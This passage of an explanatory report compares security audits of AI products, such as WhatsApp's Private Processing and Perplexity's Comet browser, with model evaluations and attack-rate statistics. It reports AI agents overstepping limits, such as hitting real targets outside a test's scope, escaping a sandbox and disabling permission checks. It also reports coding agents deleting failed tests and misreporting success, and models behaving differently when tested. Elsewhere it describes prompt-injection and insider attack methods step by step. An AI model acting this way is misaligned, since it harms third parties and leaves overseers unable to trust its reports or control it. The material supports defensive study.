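Brave is developing a competing assistant, so it has a reason to publicise a rival's problems. However, it described the attack step by step, and Perplexity accepted the original report. The findings are good evidence that users of the released browser faced a kind of attack that Perplexity had known about since April. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report only their own demonstration, so the findings don't show that criminals used it.

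### How WhatsApp's Private Processing protects messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. A language model cannot summarise encrypted text, and large models usually run on a company's servers rather than on phones. Meta therefore needed a way to process unencrypted messages on its servers without being able to read them. In its *private processing technical whitepaper*, Meta promises that sharing messages with the service does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp or anyone else.

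The design has four main protections:

- **Enclaves:** the model runs inside an enclave, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The people and software operating the physical server should not be able to read what is inside.
- **Attestation:** the processor signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The user's phone checks this statement and refuses to send messages if the check fails.
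- **A public log:** the internet company Cloudflare signs and publishes the fingerprints of approved software, so that outside researchers can find out which versions Meta has used.
- **A relay:** requests travel through another company, Fastly, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. This is meant to stop Meta from sending one person's messages to a compromised server.

Meta wants Private Processing to defend against three groups: malicious or compromised insiders, suppliers, and users who target other users. Most services trust their own staff to some extent, but Meta counts its staff as possible attackers here, so most of the serious findings concern what a dishonest Meta engineer could do.

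Meta hired a second firm, NCC Group, to examine the service. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), its cryptography, hardware and AI security teams spent 115 person-days on the work in the first half of 2025. The firm's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, of which three are medium risk, 14 low and four informational. Hess and colleagues list 28, of which eight are high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

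### Three serious flaws

The first flaw was that the original system accepted old attestations, so a phone could not verify that the server it was connecting to was a genuine enclave. Someone who broke into one enclave could copy its attestation and private key, then keep using them from an ordinary server.

Hess and colleagues describe how dishonest Meta engineers could exploit this. The engineers would buy a suitable AMD processor, run Meta's genuine software on it, and use their physical access to tamper with the machine's memory until they extracted the private key. They would then put their own server on Meta's network, between the users and the real enclave, and present the copied attestation to phones. The phones would accept it, and the server would read each message before passing it on.

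According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, the missing check could turn a single break-in into a permanent backdoor. Meta fixed this by having the phone send a random number with each new connection and requiring the attestation to include it. A copied attestation contains the wrong number, so the phone rejects it.

That attack also depended on phones checking only that an attestation came from a genuine AMD processor, not that the processor belonged to Meta. Keys extracted from compromised AMD processors were already available online, so an attacker might not have needed to buy a processor. Meta now publishes a log identifying the processors it uses. Hess and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because the log does not show where a processor came from or whether someone tampered with it before Meta enrolled it.

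The third flaw let an attacker run code inside an enclave without changing its fingerprint. The enclave loaded a settings file from the host server, and the fingerprint did not cover this file. An engineer with access to the host could add a setting that made the enclave load a malicious program at startup. The program could copy users' messages, and the attestation would still be valid. Meta's fix allows only settings on a fixed list, limits their values to 50 characters, and blocks characters that could be used to inject commands.

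All three flaws are in the software around the model. An attacker could have exploited them no matter which model Meta had chosen, and a test of the model's answers would not have revealed them.

### What each firm found and missed

Trail of Bits and NCC Group found 42 different issues between them, since seven of NCC Group's findings clearly match findings by Trail of Bits. News reports often add the two firms' lists together without removing these duplicates. heise online's *Writing Help*, for example, gives a total of 49 vulnerabilities.

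| Issue | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta supplies encryption keys directly to phones, so it could give one user a distinctive key and track them | Medium, fixed | Medium, resolved |
| Phones accept old software versions indefinitely | Medium, fixed | Informational, resolved |
| The software fingerprint does not cover a settings file | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
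| Phones accept processors that do not belong to Meta | Low, not fixed | High, partially resolved |
| Phones trust the security patch level that the processor's firmware reports | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| Phones do not check which service or log an approval belongs to | Low, fixed | High, resolved |
| The length of an encrypted response can reveal information | Informational, risk accepted | Low, unresolved |

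The overlap is a third of NCC Group's findings and a quarter of Trail of Bits', but the count depends on how strictly one matches them. For example, Bakos Lang and colleagues noticed that certificates remained valid for a year, which would let an attacker keep using a stolen key. This is closely related to the missing freshness check, but the missing random number is a separate mistake that needs its own fix. Counting the two as a match would raise the overlap to eight findings.

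A small overlap between the firms' findings suggests that both missed other flaws. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate animal populations. NCC Group found seven of Trail of Bits' 28 issues, or a quarter. If NCC Group's 21 findings were also a quarter of all the issues in the system, there would be 84 in total. The two firms found 42 different issues between them, so another 42 would remain undiscovered.

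This estimate is very rough because it assumes that the firms worked independently, examined the same things, and had an equal chance of finding each issue. If some flaws were easy for anyone to spot, the overlap would be larger and the estimate too low. If the firms concentrated on different parts of the system, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate too high. Meta was also still changing the code, so the firms may have examined different versions. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat either firm's list as complete.

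The firms missed some important issues as well as minor ones. Four of Trail of Bits' eight high-severity findings have no match among NCC Group's numbered findings. One was that the service did not check whether its graphics processors were genuine, so a fake device could have recorded users' data. NCC Group found a flaw that Trail of Bits did not list. Phones checked the proof that software was in the public log if the server sent one, but accepted the connection if it sent none.

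The number of findings is also a poor measure of an auditor's effort. NCC Group spent 115 person-days (about 23 working weeks), nearly twice as much time as Trail of Bits, but reported fewer findings. Most of the difference comes from informational entries, which describe good practice rather than immediate risks. Without them, NCC Group has 17 findings and Trail of Bits has 16.

### Why the severity ratings differ

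NCC Group rated four of the seven shared issues low risk, while Trail of Bits rated them high severity. For three of them, the difference comes mainly from the rating method. NCC Group's overall rating combines a flaw's impact, the difficulty of exploiting it, and other factors. It agreed that these three flaws could have a high impact, but rated them low overall. It considered two of them difficult to exploit and could not determine how difficult the third would be. Trail of Bits reports difficulty separately, so a flaw can have high severity even when it is hard to exploit.

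In the fourth case, the settings file, the auditors did notice different problems. Bakos Lang and colleagues saw that someone could change network addresses without detection, while Hess and colleagues realised that an attacker could use the same file to run their own code in the enclave.

Even within one firm, ratings involve judgement. NCC Group gave both the old software versions and the unverified patch level a high impact and low exploitability, but rated the old versions as medium risk overall and the patch level as low. A buyer therefore shouldn't compare two products by counting the high-severity findings in reports from different firms. The descriptions of what an attacker needs and could gain are more useful.

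### How many findings concern the model?

Only one of the 49 findings concerns how the model behaves. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered a group chat in which new members cannot see earlier messages. An attacker joins and posts a message containing instructions for the model. When another member asks for a summary, the model includes a link with details of the earlier conversation hidden in its address. If that member clicks the link, the details go to the attacker's server.

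Meta fixed this without changing the model, by stopping WhatsApp from turning addresses in summaries into clickable links. The model could still write a misleading summary, but Bakos Lang and colleagues did not consider that a serious security risk, partly because the model had no access to sensitive functions and other people in the chat would probably see the malicious message. They also read the instructions Meta gives the model and judged them suitable. Their finding does not include an attack success rate.

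A few other findings involve the model's files or the length of its output, but not its tendency to follow an attacker's instructions. For example, the service loaded the model from a file format that can contain executable code. Hess and colleagues had excluded prompt injection from their scope.

In the Comet audit, by contrast, all five published attacks relied on prompt injection. Comet's assistant could open websites and act through the user's accounts, so an attacker who controlled the model could do the same. WhatsApp's model could only produce a summary, and the main concern was that Meta's staff might read the messages. The proportion of findings about the model therefore depends on what the application lets the model do and which attackers the audit considers.

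### Repairs, accepted risks and limits

By the end of its review, NCC Group considered 16 of its 21 findings fixed. Meta had accepted the risk of four others, meaning it had decided not to make the recommended repair. One of these was that someone could learn something from the length of encrypted messages. Padding would hide the length but make messages larger, and Meta considered the leak too small to justify the work. The remaining finding was that phones accepted processors that did not belong to Meta. NCC Group marked it "not fixed" in April because Meta had only planned the repair.

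Trail of Bits recorded 16 findings as resolved, four as partially resolved and eight as unresolved. The unresolved findings were all low severity or informational. One was that an attacker could store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. Two of the partially resolved findings were high severity. One was the problem of identifying Meta's processors, and the other was that outsiders could not rebuild the enclave software from public source code, which makes it hard to confirm that the published program contains no hidden changes. Meta tightened its own controls over the software and made more of the source code public, but outsiders still cannot fully reproduce the software.

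Checking the status of each finding is more reliable than relying on a summary. The executive summary by Hess and colleagues lists a flaw in the fingerprints of private files as resolved, but their detailed fix review marks it as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for leaving it. Trail of Bits also writes in its introduction that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model, although two of the high-severity findings were only partially resolved.

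Both reports reach some favourable conclusions. Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could access users' data during processing or that the service kept it afterwards. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that the software keeps users' data private, and considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the public log includes the identities of Meta's processors. The log did not yet include them when NCC Group checked the repairs in April, but Meta later told the firm that it had begun publishing them.

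The reports also state what the auditors did not examine:

- Neither firm reviewed the services run by Fastly and Cloudflare, or the underlying technology from AMD and the chip company Nvidia.
- Both conclusions depend on Meta not secretly cooperating with Fastly or Cloudflare to defeat the protections.
- Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks on the servers or fully analyse the open-source software that runs the model.
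- NCC Group did not study in depth whether someone could insert malicious code through a software supplier or Meta's build process.

Both firms worked within a fixed amount of time while Meta was still developing the service. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that the code at launch might differ from the code they reviewed. Hess and colleagues recommend further reviews as the system develops, including a review of the graphics processor checks once Meta has fully implemented them.

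### Which audits become public

These reports are available because the clients agreed to publication. Hess and colleagues state that their report became public at Meta's request. The public version of NCC Group's report is still marked "Client Confidential" at the bottom of its pages. If Meta had refused, users would probably know little about what the auditors found.

Published audits are an unrepresentative sample because companies can choose whether to release them. A company has more reason to publish a report after it has repaired the worst problems, or if it expects the report to improve its reputation. A company with embarrassing results can keep them private, and a small vendor may see no benefit in publishing. Meta had a particular reason to publish, since Private Processing depends on persuading people that Meta cannot read their messages.

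This selection probably makes products with published audits look better than average, though not necessarily by much. Meta allowed eight high-severity findings to be published, and Perplexity allowed a description of five ways to steal a user's mail. Both companies could also say that they had found the problems before launch. The published record omits products whose makers never commissioned an audit, as well as audits that ended with serious flaws still open and a client unwilling to disclose them.

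Clients can also agree to publish only part of the results. The public account of the Comet audit explains the attacks clearly, but readers cannot tell how severe the auditors considered each one or whether they confirmed the fixes. A business deciding whether to buy an AI product can ask the vendor for the full report, including the scope, unresolved findings and fix review, under a confidentiality agreement. The public usually has only the published reports, which are not enough to estimate how often audits of AI applications find serious flaws or how often companies fix them.

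## How do model evaluations differ from security audits?

Clients decide whether outsiders see an audit report. Evaluation results are easier to find because the leading AI developers publish them in system cards, long reports that accompany new models. Someone considering the mail assistant may therefore find a two-hundred-page report on the rented model without finding anything about the assistant itself.

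### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when its instructions push it to succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes a test based on flaws in Firefox 147, an outdated version of the browser. The evaluators gave the model 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser's JavaScript engine. It had five attempts per category to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. Full marks required reading a secret and copying it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5.

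The evaluators measured that 98% with some defenses removed, so it isn't the probability that the model could take over a Firefox user's computer. They ran the engine without the browser's process sandbox, which would have confined the exploit. They also switched off the filters that Anthropic puts around its public models, to see what the underlying network could do. The next version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws.

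Other capability evaluations rely on people's judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card for Mythos 5.2 on an exercise in which teams worked with the model on scientific scenarios. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic does not make clear what higher number would have triggered its next risk threshold.

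A tendency evaluation measures what a model does when several courses of action are open to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced one such measurement partly by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute tested Claude Mythos 5's capabilities by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The records also showed how the model went about the task. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 35%.

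Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then studied the tendency deliberately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, ran the model in it, and also asked the model about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a written test of the rules would have made it look safe.

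The third kind of evaluation measures how well safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them. Some safeguards come from the model's training, and others are separate software. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, is the same network as Mythos 5.1 with stricter filters. A probe reads the network's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking, and a second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model answers blocked requests. The filters did so well on Anthropic's test set of harmful exchanges that the test can no longer measure improvement.

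Tests show that a system's resistance to prompt injection can depend heavily on its configuration. For the browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 31.5% without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's May 2026 system card. With the safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. No attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios either, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, however, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases.

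Developers often run these evaluations in sequence. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how a company first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, then adds safeguards and tests whether they work. The report explicitly excludes broader auditing.

No single score covers all three kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. The mail company cares mostly about the injection results, while a public chatbot's operator might worry more about the refusal rate.

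### Evaluations and audits compared

| | Model evaluation | Security audit of an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A trained network, with or without its safeguards | A product, including its code, data, permissions and hosting |
| Question | What can the model do, what does it tend to do, and how well do its safeguards hold? | What could a particular attacker gain from this product? |
| Assumed adversary | Often none; in safeguard tests, someone who writes prompts or plants text | Anyone in the threat model, possibly including staff and suppliers |
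| Access | The model, sometimes with its filters off or its reasoning visible | Source code, settings, test accounts and running servers |
| Method | Repeat many tasks and score them by the same rules | Follow data and permissions to find a route that works |
| Form of result | A score, a rate or a level | A list of findings with severity ratings |
| Remedy | More training, stronger filters or restricted release | A change to code, permissions or design, followed by a fix review |
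| How long it holds | Until the model, its settings, its filters or the known attacks change | Until the product, its dependencies or the known attacks change |

People most easily confuse the two when an evaluation has "security" in its name. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on more than 120 language models. Their security tests cover reworded questions and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Their simulated attacker can send unlimited queries but knows nothing about the model's internals or system prompt. They leave content filters on to test systems "as deployed", by which they mean the developer's service. None of the 46 tests could show whether the mail company's server gives one customer another customer's messages.

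A model evaluation can also be mistaken for a security audit because of its name. Anthropic runs what it calls an "automated behavioral audit", in which software examines how a model acts in many situations. In this report's terms, that is a tendency evaluation, since it does not examine a customer's application.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside evaluators early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning. Such an evaluator can learn far more about the model than the mail company's auditor will, but cannot see the assistant's permissions. Outside reviewers can also have much less to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's models using only the company's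 internal risk report.

Model evaluations and security audits have different weaknesses. An evaluator uses test tasks to estimate something harder to observe, and the tasks may measure it poorly. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, and warns that small changes to a prompt can shift the results. An auditor who manages to read another customer's mail during a test has demonstrated the harm directly, but the test copy may differ from the live product.

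An audit finding also tends to be easier to act on than an evaluation score. After NCC Group showed that a summary could carry private details in a link, Meta stopped WhatsApp from making such links clickable. A poor prompt injection score doesn't identify a line of code to fix. The developer can train the model further or add filters, but can't be sure how much either will help. The mail company can't do either to a model it rents, so it has to switch models or reduce what the model can access.

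### One working attack, or an average over many tasks

The main logical difference is that an audit finding is a claim that a weakness exists, while an evaluation result is an estimate of an average. A weakness exists if at least one action available to the attacker leads to a specified harm. One working demonstration therefore proves the claim, and even ten thousand harmless requests would not disprove it. In an evaluation, if a model fails *k* of *n* tasks, *k*/*n* estimates how often it would fail on tasks of that type. A harder set of tasks would give a different number.

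A weakness can therefore exist even when the measured rate is close to zero. One of the attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser worked only when it contained three spelling mistakes. An evaluator sampling ordinary wordings might never have tried that version, but the auditors needed only one success to report the attack.

When no attack succeeds in an evaluation, the result puts an upper limit on the success rate for similar attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, zero successes would mean that the true success rate was probably below about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But evaluators choose their scenarios, and attackers look for whatever the evaluators left out. Gray Swan's 2.0% success rate for the same model came from a different set of attacks, with 15 attempts allowed for each, so it does not contradict the browser result.

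In capability evaluations, low scores are weaker evidence than high ones because a model may fail due to poor instructions or giving up too soon. On ExploitBench, a test that awards up to 16 flags for progress towards an exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt. The average rose to 12.61 when the test software told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The first score understated what the model could do, and other prompting might have raised the second. By contrast, 245 working Firefox exploits show that the model can write them, so a capability evaluation can also prove an existence claim.

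A clean audit means the auditors found nothing within the agreed scope and time. The small overlap between the two WhatsApp audits shows how much capable auditors can miss. But auditors can sometimes rule out a particular failure by reading the code. If every request to send mail must pass through a confirmation screen, the model can't send unconfirmed mail by that route, whatever it writes, as long as the code runs as written. Nobody can yet inspect a large network's weights and establish how it will respond to every possible email, so model evaluators have to rely on samples.

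### Four cases

The mail company could rent a model that resisted every injection in its evaluation and still run a server that returns any message whose identifier a logged-in user enters. A dishonest customer could then read other people's mail by changing a number in the web address. The application would fail its audit even though the model had passed its evaluation, because the attack doesn't involve the model. The serious flaws in WhatsApp's Private Processing were also of this type.

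A dangerous model can also be part of a secure application. Suppose the company used Mythos 5.1, which has a near-perfect record of writing Firefox exploits, in a version of the assistant that only summarises. This version has no tools for sending mail or fetching pages, stores nothing between conversations, reads only the current customer's mailbox, and displays plain text. An auditor might find no way for a stranger to extract mail from it, although a hostile message could still produce a misleading summary. The auditor's conclusion could change if the company let the model run code in a sandbox, because the sandbox would have to contain a model skilled at writing exploits. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

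Anthropic relies on a similar separation when it sells its strongest models. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Because the underlying model is the same, the protection against misuse comes from the filters and the access rules. Anthropic judged that getting past the previous version's filters was extremely difficult but not impossible.

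Anthropic's agent Cowork had weaknesses in both the model and the system around it. The security firm PromptArmor used a prompt injection to make the agent send private data out through Anthropic's own API address, which its sandbox allowed. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with the small Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic had also disclosed in a system card that persistent attackers got past its defences more than half the time. A more resistant model might have ignored the injection. Blocking or restricting access to that address would have stopped this theft even if the model had obeyed.

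Ideally, an assistant passes both the evaluation and the audit because its model rarely follows planted instructions and its software limits the damage when the model does. A buyer would still need to read the conditions under which each was done. The evaluation might not have included invoices with false payment details, and the auditor might have run out of time before testing attachments. If both gaps concern the same feature, the two good results provide little evidence about it.

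### When a model recognises a test

A model can often tell from its input that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to recognise a test, and evaluation invariance as behaving the same way regardless. Awareness affects scores only if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, writes that a model might mislead evaluators by underperforming on capability tests (sandbagging) or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

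Such recognition appears to be becoming more common. Anthropic checked its models' internal activity for signs of it. cheema reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's behavioural audit, the reviewing software connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

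Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks. The result does show how quickly conclusions about behaviour can become outdated, since peralice had written only four days earlier about models' failure to stop cheating in obvious tests.

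A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't always improve its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. But more recent work by Google DeepMind, quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, found that the effect depends on how the model interprets the test's purpose. Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that the real rate of bad behaviour must be higher.

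Capability scores can be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information online, and decrypted its answers. Those answers were correct, but they did not measure search skill.

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal some of these cases, and OpenAI gives certain evaluators access to it, but this may become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. Even experts with full records can disagree about why a model behaved well. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of the AISI exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude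 Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

Researchers can avoid artificial scenarios by studying ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. These rates describe behaviour with real users, but the sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so other companies' rates may differ. Researchers also have to wait until people are using the agents, and rare attacks may not appear in the records.

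A wrongly set permission is a flaw regardless of what the model believes. When an auditor sends a forged request directly to the mail assistant's tool code, the model isn't running. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Checking the network settings would have revealed the connection, but it could not have been closed by asking the models about their surroundings.

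A model's awareness that it is being tested can still affect the parts of an audit that involve the model. An auditor who sends hostile emails to a test mailbox full of obviously invented messages may get a lower success rate than a real attacker would. Realistic names and correspondence reduce that risk. If the model obeys a hostile email, the auditor should not dismiss the result because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning makes such claims.

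### Do agents erase the difference?

In older software, fixed rules determine who may open a file or send a message. An agent's owner often grants it broad access and leaves the model to judge which requests to carry out. If the mail assistant can send anything to anyone, only the model's tendency to ignore hidden instructions stops a stranger from using one to obtain the customer's tax documents. On this view, the model is the access control, its attack success rate is a security measurement, and separating evaluations from audits no longer makes sense.

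The objection correctly describes how some agents work, but an auditor would treat that arrangement as a design choice the company could change. Other software still carries out the model's requests, so an auditor can assume that the model always obeys the attacker and record a finding if the result is unacceptable. Penligent, a security vendor, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as saying that developers should limit the impact of manipulation even when it succeeds. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) draws the same lesson, arguing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

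Fixed rules cannot settle every case. An assistant that answers suppliers must be allowed to write to them, and no simple permission can separate a correct reply from one that accepts a false invoice. Without the model's discretion, the product would lose most of its value. The remaining risk depends on how the model behaves, so an auditor needs evaluation results for the same model version, prompts and safeguards that the company uses. The audit report should list those results as an assumption, because a change of model could invalidate them even if the company's code stays the same.

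Capable agents also complicate the threat model. In internal use, Anthropic caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting helper agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. A permission check that the agent can switch off is still a flaw in the application, and an auditor can find it by reading the configuration. Evaluation results help the auditor decide how thoroughly to test such checks and whether to list the agent itself as a possible attacker.

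## How far do a model's test scores predict the security of an application?

A published attack success rate often describes a single attempt. Someone who wants a customer's tax documents can send the mail assistant as many emails as they like, so the mail company needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed over many attempts and how much harm a success would do. A typical injection test counts an attack as successful when the model makes the harmful request, but in a real product the request takes effect only if the surrounding code carries it out.

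### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. If the developer cut the rate to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts would fall to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts would bring it back to 63%. When *p* is small, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of success if the developer cuts *p* to a tenth.

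The attempts don't all have to target the same person. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who sends one hostile email to each of 10,000 customers can expect ten successes. The expected number is the same even if the attempts are not independent, although the actual number could then vary much more.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

An attacker gains little by sending the same email to the same assistant repeatedly, because a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again. In an extreme case, one assistant in a hundred always obeys a particular email and the other 99 never do. The attack then has a 1% chance of working on an assistant picked at random, and the chance of at least one success is still 1% after a hundred repeats on that assistant. More generally, if each situation has its own fixed success rate and the attacker only repeats the attack, the overall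 chance of at least one success lies between *p* and the formula's result.

Attacks on AI agents can succeed more often when attackers are able to retry them. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of indirect prompt injection. The testers gave an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordinary tasks, such as handling email, in which it came across data containing an attack. Across five harmful goals, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

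Later tests used stronger models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan measured how often attacks on that model succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. The table compares these results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

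| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a screen (Anthropic) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

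The last row shows that an average can hide large differences between scenarios. Anthropic's figures imply that about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate there was about 7.5%, so an attacker who made nine attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. The mail company would therefore want to know whether its product resembles the scenario where attacks succeeded, which the average of 0.54% can't show.

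Averages can also combine harms of very different severity. One of CAISI's five goals was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because the damage would be great. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was dangerous and often successful.

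### Attackers who adapt

The formula can also give too low a figure, because a competent attacker changes the attack after each failure, which raises *p* from one attempt to the next. This effect can be large. CAISI staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on one set of user tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging tools for which the team had not designed them.

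*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using attackers who adapt. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used programs that propose attacks, score the results and modify the most promising ones for the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

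The programs defeated most of the defences more than 90% of the time:

- Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from real instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.
- MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injection. The success rate rose from 2% to 96%.
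- Four filters try to detect hostile text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

One email that got past a filter said that a new company policy required employees to log every calendar change by deleting a temporary tracking file, and it gave the file's number. The email contained no obvious attack, and a filter that blocked such messages would probably block many real office emails too.

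Unlike a stranger writing to the mail assistant, the attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much a typical criminal would have to spend to break them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. In one comparison, human participants together broke every scenario, while the search program broke 69%.

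### What competitions measure

Public competitions let many people adapt their attacks at once. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

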